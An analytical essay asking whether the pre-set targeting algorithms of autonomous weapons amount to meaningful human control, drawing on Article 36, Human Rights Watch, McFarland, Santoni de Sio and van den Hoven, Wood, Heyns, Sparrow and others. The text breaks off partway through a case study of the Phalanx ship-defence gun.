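# Does a weapon's pre-set algorithm count as meaningful human control?

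## Background: what human control over a weapon means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. Selecting means picking out an object as a target, and engaging means applying force to it. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) similarly defines these weapons as acting on sensor processing rather than human inputs. Weapons that fit this definition have existed for a long time, and include landmines, naval mines, some missile-defence guns and some anti-tank shells.

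Meaningful human control is a disputed standard that requires people to have more than nominal control over the use of force. Hardly anyone defends a weapon under no human control at all, so the dispute is over what counts as control. A weapon's developer (the people and firms who design, program, train and test its software) sets the targeting rules months or years before anyone fires it. Some people hold that these rules already are human control, because people wrote them. Others hold that software in a complicated environment does things nobody intended, and that writing it is different from controlling it. Judging between these views requires knowing how such a weapon gets from a sensor reading to a shot, and who makes each decision along the way.

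### From sensor reading to shot

Richard Moyes described how sensor-driven weapons work in a 2019 paper for Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons policy. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, a computer analyses the data, and if the result meets certain conditions, the weapon applies force at that time and place. No person looks at the data before this happens. Moyes contrasts this with a gun, an ordinary artillery shell or an aircraft bomb, where a person chooses a place and a moment in the belief that the target is there. A sensor-driven weapon instead applies force to whatever meets its conditions, and the commander does not know exactly where or when that will be.

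Somebody has to describe what the weapon may strike in terms that a sensor can register. This description, called the target profile, is the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. It may be a weight, a heat shape, the sound of a ship or a radar signature. The simplest profiles need no software. In a typical anti-personnel landmine, a spring gives way under more than 10 kilograms, while an anti-vehicle mine needs more than 150. The anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but other people, animals and vehicles also weigh more than 10 kilograms. Moyes writes that a target profile is "always only an approximation of intent". The longer a weapon runs and the more objects it meets, the more likely it is to respond to something its user didn't intend as a target. Designers can narrow a profile, but it will then miss real targets whose readings fall slightly outside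 it. A crude profile catches things that nobody meant to hit, so its user must be stricter about where the weapon operates.

The division of labour is easiest to see in a sensor-fused shell such as the German SMArt 155, the worked example in Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). The developer sets the profile, for instance the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine. The commander, who decides to use the weapon in a particular attack, positions the search area shortly before launch. Limits set for one use are called mission parameters, and they can cover area, duration, type of target and number of attacks. The operator activates or supervises the weapon. Here the operator is the gun crew, which cannot control the shell after firing it. Over the search area, the shell strikes the first object that matches the profile. That object should be a tank, but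 Article 36 points out that the engine heat of a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match too.

What the shell hits therefore depends on which vehicles are in the area. Suppose the profile fits all large engines, and the area holds three tanks and one lorry, each equally likely to come under the sensor first. The chance of hitting a lorry is one in four. With nine lorries and the same software, it rises to three in four.

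The commander can allow for this only if the developer has explained what the profile covers. In Moyes's view, a commander need not know the sensor values but must know what they mean in practice, including which unintended objects will set the weapon off. In his example, developers test a general engine-heat profile only against armoured vehicles, then tell the commander that the weapon targets armoured vehicles. Even a careful commander would then misjudge what the weapon might strike.

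People have direct control when they act during selection and engagement, by approving a target or calling off a strike. They have indirect control through limits set beforehand. All control over the shell is indirect, and two sets of people exercise it at two different times.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and soldiers usually describe the human's role in a weapon's use as being in, on or out of "the loop". *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), gives the usual definitions. A weapon with a human in the loop delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects targets and fires without any human input or interaction.

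*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the image of a human "in the loop" to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a United States Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop using the image, partly because whether someone is in the loop depends on how one defines the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, is in the loop if the loop is the whole task of driving, but only on it if the loop is the management of speed and distance. The sensor-fused shell raises the same problem. The commander is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to fire, but out of it if the loop is only the choice of which vehicle to strike.

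DiNapoli also objects that the loop terms don't specify how good the human's control must be. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. Human Rights Watch had recognized a version of this problem in 2012, and counted a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" if the supervision was limited enough. The loop terms also ignore what people do earlier, in design and testing. This defect matters most for the dispute over pre-set algorithms. If the loop covers only the moment of firing, it excludes the people who wrote the profile, but widening it to include them would put a human in the loop of every weapon.

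A finer scale helps somewhat. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), adapt one from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, with five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages, and a supervising person can abort.
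5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of the mission that people defined at activation, with no further human involvement.

Autonomous weapon systems, as defined above, fall into the last two levels. At level five, the only human control is what the developer and the commander did beforehand.

### Where the phrase came from

"Meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine note was less firm. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. According to the note, this would be entirely legal if the controlling system had properly assessed the legal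 principles.

In *Killer Robots*, published in April 2013, Article 36 compared the promise with the doctrine note and asked what "human control" meant. The organisation wanted international law to impose a positive duty to ensure meaningful human control over each individual attack. It named three requirements. The operator and those planning the attack need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

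In the same paper, Article 36 expected that a human would always set some parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, but said that this "alone is clearly not sufficient human control". Two months later, in a Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a British minister conceded that a few defensive systems could run in an automatic mode, but offered the reassurance that a person was always involved in setting that mode's parameters.

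In November 2013 Article 36 took the idea to delegates in Geneva at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW ever since, from 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In a memorandum, Article 36 asked the delegates how far computer programming can operate as a form of "human" control. The phrase spread quickly. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) counts at least nine states that addressed human control at the CCW's 2014 meeting of experts, and at least 27 that did so a year later.

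People who called for "meaningful human control" did not all mean the same thing by it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that many speakers had dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether people were to control the weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. Some took control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision. Others thought that good design and reliable functioning could provide it. Other phrases are also in use. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the United Nations text of 2026 refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Six years after the phrase "meaningful human control" appeared, Amoroso and Tamburrini still called the requirement little more than an empty box. Article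 36 has always acknowledged this. It says that "meaningful" marks a threshold states have yet to define, and that "sufficient" or "effective" would be just as vague until they do.

### The law that control has to serve

The word "attack" in Article 36's demand comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The main treaty on the conduct of fighting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Three of the protocol's rules matter most here.

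Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) records that this rule also binds states as custom, in civil wars as well as wars between states. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

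Suppose a commander wants to destroy an army lorry full of ammunition, parked outside a village bakery. The rule of distinction allows an attack on the lorry but not on the bakery. The rule of proportionality requires the commander to weigh the expected harm to people queuing for bread against the military value of destroying the ammunition. As precautions, the commander checks that the lorry still carries shells, waits until the bakery has shut, chooses a smaller warhead, and calls off the attack if a bus pulls up alongside.

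A lorry's heat signature shows almost nothing about whether the lorry is a lawful target. Under the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so the same lorry may be a lawful target on Monday and a civilian vehicle on Thursday, with the same heat signature on both days. In a background paper for Article 36 (2016), Moyes contends that a person must judge the difference, because the legal duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means human beings. On this account, a machine that fires at the heat pattern of armoured vehicles does not apply the law. It carries out a process that a commander has taken into account in judging whether the attack is lawful.

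This explains the insistence on individual attacks. One attack may involve several strikes on several objects, but Moyes argues that it must have some boundary in space and time. Otherwise a commander could approve a whole campaign as lawful on balance while parts of it were crimes. He fears that autonomous weapons will broaden what counts as one attack, so that a single approval covers ever wider areas and longer periods. Some lawyers dispute that the treaty requires a human judgement for each attack. On another reading, the rules on precautions require a certain analysis but do not specify whether a person or a machine must perform it. States have not settled the question.

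### The elements of control

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper that Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote for the CCW's April 2016 meeting, is the fullest early attempt to define "meaningful human control". They start from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. They treat a technology as a tool for turning a user's intent into an outcome in a particular context, and ask what gives the user control over it.

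Roff and Moyes's first element of meaningful human control is technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. People can predict how it will respond, its failures are not catastrophic, and a practical user (not an ideal one in a laboratory) can find out why it did what it did. The second element is accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the place of use. The third is timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and for very fast systems Roff and Moyes allow that another system or process, rather than a person, might intervene. The fourth is accountability to a certain standard, which extends beyond the commander to the organisations that produced the weapon.

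Human control over a weapon depends in large part on predictability, which depends only partly on the machine. A weapon can respond to each sensor reading exactly as its makers specified and still give unforeseeable results if nobody has described the place to the user. Article 36's background paper concludes that, in places of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer run mean less predictability and so less control. A wide stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land because the sea is simpler.

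Roff and Moyes spread these elements over three layers: before a war, during attacks, and afterwards, when someone must answer for the results. They expect people to exercise control in the first layer, where developers do their part, but they do not accept this as a substitute for control during attacks. A commander at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone must make a legal judgement, has to judge each attack, and orders from higher up cannot replace that judgement. However, they leave for negotiation the extent to which aspects of human control can "be programmed into autonomous technologies". They also do not say how much predictability or information is sufficient, which they regard as a political choice. Readers can therefore use the list to tell whether one arrangement gives people more control than another, but not how much control is enough.

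### Three questions that the debate runs together

Much of the disagreement about pre-set algorithms comes from treating three questions as one.

A targeting rule is a human's if a human set it, which is usually easy to establish for a fixed profile. In a landmine, for example, someone chose the strength of the spring.

Control over the outcome of using a weapon depends on what happens later, in a place that the person who wrote its rule may never have seen. A mine's designer fully decides the rule that sets it off but has no say in who steps on it. A commander who fences the minefield and posts a guard adds control that the designer did not have. Similarly, UNIDIR says that a software system can behave predictably for its programmer yet produce real-world results that a commander could not foresee, and that even a predictable action can have a surprising effect.

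Whether that control is enough for law and morality depends on its purpose. Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three purposes. Control must act as a fail-safe against malfunctions that would harm protected people, allow someone to be held responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property. Good engineering helps with the first but does much less for the third. Human Rights Watch and IHRC hold that a machine cannot comprehend the value of a life, so leaving it to determine whom to kill offends human dignity. If they are right, a target profile that matched only enemy soldiers, without error, would still be objectionable. But people don't generally demand perfect control of older weapons. Shells land off target and intelligence is sometimes mistaken, and the law tolerates some uncertainty about both.

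The three answers can lead to different conclusions about the same weapon, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. An accident report may show that the developers did not control an outcome, but it cannot show that the rule was not theirs, and it has no bearing on whether killing by profile is undignified. Proof that people wrote every line of the code does not show that they controlled the outcome.

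### Four questions for any case

Four questions make it easier to judge a particular weapon or incident. We can try them on a hypothetical case in which the sensor-fused shell has struck a school bus.

1. What did the developer fix? The heat profile, the sensor, and the rule that the shell strikes the first match.
2. What did the commander set at the time of use? The position of the search area and the moment of launch, and through them roughly how long the shell would search.
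3. What was left to the surroundings? Which engines were running in the area, and which of them came first under the sensor.
4. Did the result match what anyone intended? The shell did what its developers had specified, since the bus fell within the profile. But the developers meant it for combat vehicles, the commander wanted a tank, and the gun crew wanted what the commander wanted. Nobody intended the bus.

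## The argument that software written by people is human control

When a sensor-fused shell strikes a school bus, it carries out a rule that somebody wrote. On one view, this means that the shell was under human control all along. Tim McFarland set out the case for that view in 2018, in a post for the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog that gives his own opinion rather than the organisation's. His argument runs roughly as follows:

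1. People write the software that runs an autonomous weapon system. The software may not reach its results as a person would, but people define the process it follows.
2. Unless something malfunctions, the software determines everything the weapon does, including whether it attacks, in what circumstances, and how it responds to changes around it.
3. A weapon is an inanimate object and cannot make decisions, so there is no second decision-maker that could take control away from people.
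4. Anyone choosing between an autonomous weapon and an ordinary one is therefore choosing between two kinds of human decision. A person makes one of them live, during the attack. People specified the other earlier, and a machine executes it.
5. Autonomous control is therefore a form of human control, even if nobody can watch the weapon or intervene.

McFarland accepts that an autonomous weapon "selects" targets in a technical sense, but he finds the word misleading because a person decided to activate the weapon knowing that an attack might follow. He concedes that this decision changes as the weapon's task gets wider. Operators may still choose individual targets, much as they would with a manual weapon, or they may make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and rely on the software for the rest.

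McFarland requires more for "meaningful human control" than that people wrote the software. He says people must take whatever measures are necessary, human or technical, to ensure that the operation follows the commander's intent and respects the law and any other constraints. They should use an autonomous weapon only as far as they can show that it works within those constraints, which may or may not require a person in or on the loop. Without such requirements, every landmine would qualify and the phrase would exclude nothing. When a reader asked what was "meaningful" about control through software, McFarland replied that one has to judge the combined effect of everything that restrains the weapon, including live input from an operator and instructions in the code.

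He also keeps objections about human dignity and the public conscience separate from the question of control. He thinks that if these objections are persuasive, states should require human involvement for those reasons and not present it as a matter of control.

Other readers asked about weapons that learn. One accepted that programmers had control until the machine learned something, but could not see how they kept it afterwards. McFarland answered that developers would have to restrict in advance what the weapon could learn, and to verify and validate the learning software like any other program. He left open whether developers must anticipate every change in the weapon's behaviour or only keep the changes within acceptable limits, and whether each significant new behaviour needs its own legal review or lawyers should review the learning process itself. He agreed that the answers could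 change the debate. They also affect his second premise. In a weapon that learns, the software people wrote determines how the weapon's behaviour will develop in response to data, and the data come from elsewhere. Tested limits on what the weapon can learn might keep it under control, but the control would then come from the limits, and the fact that people wrote the software would add little.

### Causing a behaviour and controlling it

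The second premise is doubtful even for software that never learns. A program determines how a weapon will respond to each possible sensor reading, but the reading also depends on the weapon's surroundings, so the program alone doesn't settle what the weapon will do. The developer chooses the responses, and usually how the sensors turn the surroundings into readings, but has no say in the surroundings themselves.

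What a weapon's sensor can detect limits what programming can achieve. An army lorry that is a lawful target on Monday but not on Thursday gives off the same heat on both days, so a heat sensor gives the program the same input. Whatever rule the developer writes, the weapon will do the same thing on both days, and on one of them it will be wrong. A better sensor might solve the problem, as might a commander who makes sure that the weapon runs only on Monday.

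A thermostat shows the same gap between writing a rule and controlling a result. Suppose engineers design one for a living room, to turn the boiler on when the air around it falls below 19°C and off when it reaches 21°C. A family mounts it in the hall, beside a wood stove. On a January night the stove keeps the hall at 23°C, so the boiler stays off and the baby's bedroom upstairs falls to 11°C. The thermostat followed the engineers' rule exactly, and that rule kept the boiler off, but the engineers did not control the bedroom's temperature in any sense that matters to the parents.

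Controlling an outcome requires causing it in a way that would still have produced what someone intended if circumstances had been different. A thermostat in the living room meets this requirement, because on a colder night the boiler would have run for longer. One beside the stove doesn't, because the stove's heat could have kept the boiler off even if the bedroom had dropped to freezing. A single good result doesn't prove control, since on a mild night the bedroom might stay at the 19°C everybody wanted by luck, with the boiler off.

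The parents can restore control without changing the rule, by moving the thermostat or letting the fire go out. To do this, they need to know what the thermostat measures and what is near it, but not how it works inside. In terms of the four questions, the engineers chose the sensor and the two temperatures, the parents chose the location, the warm hall was part of the surroundings, and nobody intended the cold bedroom.

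McFarland could accept all this, since his stricter standard already requires measures that ensure the intended result. But it leaves his fifth step with very little content, because the engineers' thermostat is under "human control" in his first sense even while the baby freezes.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, turned the difference between causing and controlling into two conditions. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, an agoraphobe may see that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but stay indoors because of his phobia. His mind causes what he does,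 but he lacks what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call "rational control". They treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and apply the same requirements to it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition is tracking, which means that a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final on television, see Federer about to beat Nadal, and switch off, sure that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing last year's final between the same two men. Federer later wins this year's final too. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed it even if he had lost, so you didn't know it. Similarly, a system that checks a target for children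 must report them if they are there and not report them if they aren't. It must also respond to its users' reasons, changing its behaviour if the facts give them reason to change their plans. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfect reliability, and expect people to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases where responsibility traces back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

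When many people share the work, those who understand a weapon may not be those who take responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but assume that commanders will handle them. The commanders accept that the decision to use the weapon is theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Although nobody means any harm and the weapon's makers understand it, the weapon is still outside meaningful human control because no single person both understands it and feels answerable for it.

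Developers can be the relevant humans under either condition. A system may track the reasons of its designers, its programmers or even legislators, and responsibility can be traced back to a designer as well as to a commander. In principle, then, the developer of a fixed algorithm could provide meaningful human control.

To meet the tracking condition, a developer would have to know the range of situations the weapon will encounter and give it sensors that register the differences that matter. The sensor-fused shell's heat profile does this well enough on a firing range where only target vehicles have hot engines, but not over a town where buses have them too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. For example, a city can give automated cars a separate lane if they cannot deal safely with cyclists. Developers can seldom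 change a battlefield in this way, though commanders can sometimes choose to fight elsewhere.

To meet the tracing condition, a developer would have to understand the weapon's effects where people will use it, and expect to answer for them. This is plausible for a firm that builds a weapon for one navy and one task, tests it in those conditions and stays involved, but much less so for a firm that sells the same weapon to a buyer it doesn't know for a war it never considered. Developers also have a duty to make it practicable for users to check the system. An airline pilot, for example, should check that the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do, but he can't do so unless its designers have made that possible.

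Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged in 2018 that robotic weapons could not follow the reasoning that the law of war requires. A weapon that began attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would therefore be outside meaningful human control. They allowed that a future weapon might qualify if people confined it to the right kind of operation. They also warned that control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander might carry out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the law. The weapon's behaviour would then track her reasons, and the crime would be traceable to her.

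### Control through limits on use

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, gives a much fuller defence of control that people set in advance. He thinks that requiring control of each individual attack amounts to a ban, because it would rule out missile-defence systems that hardly anyone objects to. He aims to show that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can guide it or call it back.

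In his view, people control such a weapon by what they do before launch. They can limit what it can physically do. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. They can restrict where and when it is used. They can also set the parameters it uses to pick targets, such as which sensors must agree, how confident the software must be, and which markings put an object off limits.

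Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when farmers have gone home but enemy tanks are still deployed. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, the commander might switch off the seismic sensor. Where there are many kinds of vehicle, the commander might also require a visual match.

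This arrangement answers the problem of the lorry on Monday and Thursday. A tank and a bulldozer give the weapon the same reading, so no rule can separate them, but the commander can keep the weapon from encountering the bulldozer. The arrangement also passes the test that the thermostat failed, because the weapon would still have struck tanks if there had been more of them or if they had been parked elsewhere in the area. It fails if the commander is mistaken about the farmers.

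Wood also wants each use of the weapon to follow from a definite human decision. If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do it, then in Wood's view the soldier has willed each strike it makes on them. He calls such a weapon a "will-extending" system, in contrast to "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over the judgement. His main example of offloading is software that recommends targets to an analyst, who comes to trust it and approves whatever it proposes. He thinks this analyst, though in the loop, may have less control than a soldier who launched a weapon and cannot recall it. Following Sean Welsh, he separates the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and holds that meaningful control depends on the policy loop.

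He attaches strict conditions. Users must know the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee its effects, and merely launching it is not enough. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and he assumes that everyone involved is trying to obey the law. His position is therefore much narrower than the claim that a weapon is under human control because people wrote its code. Most of the control he describes belongs to the commander. The developer's role is to build in settings the commander can adjust and to explain what the weapon cannot do. If the developer had fixed everything, the commander could choose only when and where to launch.

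Wood rejects the tracking condition, and he also uses a thermostat as an example. He sets his office to 72°F. A visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill if the room is too cold. This is a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat has no information about it. Wood maintains that the thermostat is still under his control and that he is at fault if he forgets about his colleague. International law also does not require weapons to respond to reasons.

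This is a good reply to anyone who expects the machine itself to weigh reasons. But tracking applies to people and machines together, and an occupant who can turn the dial and his thermostat do, together, respond to a colleague's illness. Wood mentions a harder case in passing, in which he can set the thermostat only early in the morning. If the colleague rings at noon to announce the visit, Wood's reasoning implies that the thermostat is as much under his control as before. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would presumably say that he lost some control when the dial locked. A weapon that keeps running for hours after its last instruction raises the same disagreement, with higher stakes.

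Wood also argues that nobody ever fully controls outcomes. A man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun, though not where the bullets land, and he is using that control criminally. If an uncertain outcome were enough to destroy control, a gust of wind would destroy it too. The tracking condition can allow for wind because it only requires a threshold of reliability. The blind shooter is a harder case, because if he has meaningful human control, then such control does not protect the people below. Wood would leave the danger to them to other rules. He says, for example, that an unpredictable weapon may break the rule of distinction without being out of control. His position is consistent, but most people who ask about control want to know whether the weapon will hit what its users meant it to hit. His position also fits poorly with his own demand that users be able to foresee the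 results.

Whether commanders can be as competent as Wood requires is partly an empirical question. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, Elke Schwarz rejects the assumption that people remain fully in charge of complex tools. Psychologists have found that people tend to trust a computer's output and not to look for evidence against it. Software also registers only what someone has turned into data, which suits fixed categories such as chairs and birds better than enmity or friendship. Schwarz cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms took 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes, for reasons that took years to work out. Wood makes similar points about software that recommends targets. But a commander who relies on such software to learn what is in square D-14 may set a weapon's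 parameters with the same misplaced trust.

### What programmers cannot foresee

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, denies that programming a weapon is enough to control it. He writes that highly autonomous robots "can perform functions that those who programme or deploy them cannot foresee", and that they are outside human control to the extent that this happens. His reasons are that some machines change their behaviour as they learn and that war is too chaotic for anyone to foresee and program every scenario.

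The first reason does not apply to a fixed algorithm, but the second does. The usual reply is that people can limit what a weapon does without foreseeing everything it will meet. In an empty stretch of desert, a weapon may come across something no programmer imagined and still have no civilians to hit. Heyns largely agrees. He says that an operator who sends a weapon where there are no civilians has made the decisions about distinction and proportionality by choosing the terrain, and has exercised control from the "wider loop". Likewise, a programmer who loads a particular person's face into the weapon has already made the decision about distinction. Heyns can even imagine meaningful human control where people do nothing beyond the original programming, provided that someone has a real power to override the weapon and enough time to use it. Wood does not require an override, and he and Heyns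 disagree more about this than about foresight.

Heyns has another objection, which would hold even with perfect foresight. He argues that developing an autonomous weapon means deciding in advance to kill people, in the abstract and on the basis of hypothetical scenarios. He compares it to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature condemns everyone who meets certain criteria and no judge may consider the individual case. He also cites Germany's Constitutional Court, which in 2006 struck down a law that let the defence minister authorise shooting down a hijacked airliner.

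The comparison with a court is imperfect because, as Heyns notes, the law of war lets commanders target people by category, for instance as members of the enemy's forces, without establishing that each one poses a threat. A judge who sentenced people that way would violate their rights. Despite this difference, one can still make the narrower demand that somebody consider the particular attack in its actual circumstances. A commander who sets tight limits an hour before launch can come close to doing that, but a developer who wrote the target profile six years earlier cannot.

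### Who answers for the result

The best-known argument from responsibility is Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines that an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The machine did not malfunction or misunderstand its orders. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

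Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine itself could be held responsible for the deaths the weapon causes. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, and then whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. If the system learns from experience, it will also make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander would be answerable if the weapon were merely unpredictable, as with artillery shells that land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish an officer for choices that the officer's orders did not determine. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. He concludes that using weapons that choose their own targets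 would be unethical, since a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

This "responsibility gap" is a weaker objection to fixed algorithms than people often suppose. Sparrow is writing about machines that form and revise something like their own beliefs and values. He says existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A weapon that matches sensor readings to a fixed profile belongs in the same category. However, his point about warnings counts against the argument from programming. If a manufacturer can pass responsibility to the buyer by disclosing a flaw, then writing the rule does not make the manufacturer answerable for the result. Who wrote the software would then be a poor guide to who has the kind of control that responsibility depends on.

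Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap even for weapons that learn. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a reply to Sparrow, programmers still control when and how a weapon learns and can predict its behaviour in general terms, which is enough to hold them responsible. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Himmelreich argues that the case for a gap depends on the false assumption that commanders have no control over whether the weapon inflicts harm.

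The objection persists in a different form. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) stresses that when an opaque learning system fails, it is hard to find the cause and so to assign responsibility. This is largely a problem of evidence, because somebody may well be to blame but investigators cannot show who. A fixed and documented rule makes their task easier. Leveringhaus (2022) surveyed the arguments from responsibility, dignity and human agency, and found that some of them fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones. He concluded that the present problem with autonomous weapons is their unpredictability.

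### The freedom not to fire

The legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, would object even to predictable autonomous weapons. They assume for the sake of argument that such weapons can follow international humanitarian law as well as soldiers do, or better. They still object because the law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to, and a soldier can always decide not to.

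Shany and Shereshevsky take an example from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, by way of the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell clearly saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He had every right to shoot but didn't, partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow creature rather than a Fascist. An autonomous weapon would have fired if the soldier matched its target profile. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that such weapons would always use all the force the law permits against every lawful target. They also think it matters to human dignity that people on both sides can believe the outcome is still open.

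Shany and Shereshevsky define meaningful human control narrowly, as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision while the weapon is engaging. This definition excludes everything the developer does, so it rules out the argument from programming without refuting it. They acknowledge that if programmers enable a weapon to carry out a lawful attack on a lawful target, it is not obvious how the programmers' decision differs morally from that of a soldier who pulls the trigger. They answer that the soldier could have done otherwise at the last moment, out of compassion, on principle or on a whim.

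Shany and Shereshevsky offer two replies to their own argument. If autonomous weapons saved enough lives, that might outweigh the loss of choice. Developers might also one day build weapons that sometimes hold fire when the law would let them shoot. But they see few signs that states plan to do this, and the restraint would itself be pre-programmed. One could add that commanders can also show mercy by setting mission parameters tighter than the law requires. But they can do this only for situations they foresee, and they would not foresee every detail that might lead a soldier to hold fire.

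Soldiers who are free to depart from the script are also free to shoot prisoners. Shany and Shereshevsky recognise that anyone who relies on soldiers' compassion must also account for their anger and cruelty. They try to avoid this difficulty by basing their case on choice itself, whatever the motive. This commits them to valuing the choice even when a machine would have behaved better, which readers who care mainly about the number of deaths will reject.

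Ordinary weapons already take away some of this freedom. A gunner cannot call back a shell in flight, but he decides to fire it less than a minute before it lands. With an autonomous weapon, the last human choice may come hours before the strike, and the developer's choices came years before that. Heyns confines his argument to force against human beings, and the objection from lost choice is also strongest in those cases. It is weaker when the target is an incoming missile, because there is nobody on board whom a human could choose to spare.

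## The Phalanx ship-defence gun: fixed rules in a simple setting

The argument from programming is most persuasive for a weapon that shoots down missiles, which carry nobody and leave little time to think. The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that protects a warship from missiles and aircraft that have got past the ship's other defences. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, link its development to the sinking of the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967 by low-flying missiles from Egyptian boats. The gun entered service in 1980. Twenty-two navies were using it by 2007, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes the original version as "completely autonomous".

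### From radar contact to burst

In automatic mode, the gun goes through five steps without anyone approving a target. The distances below are NavWeaps' figures for a version introduced in 1988.

1. Search: a radar on the gun's mount scans continuously from the horizon to straight overhead.
2. Threat test: the computer works out the speed and path of each object the radar picks up, and compares them with stored limits. It ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres.
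3. Tracking: a second radar follows the chosen threat while motors swing the gun towards it.
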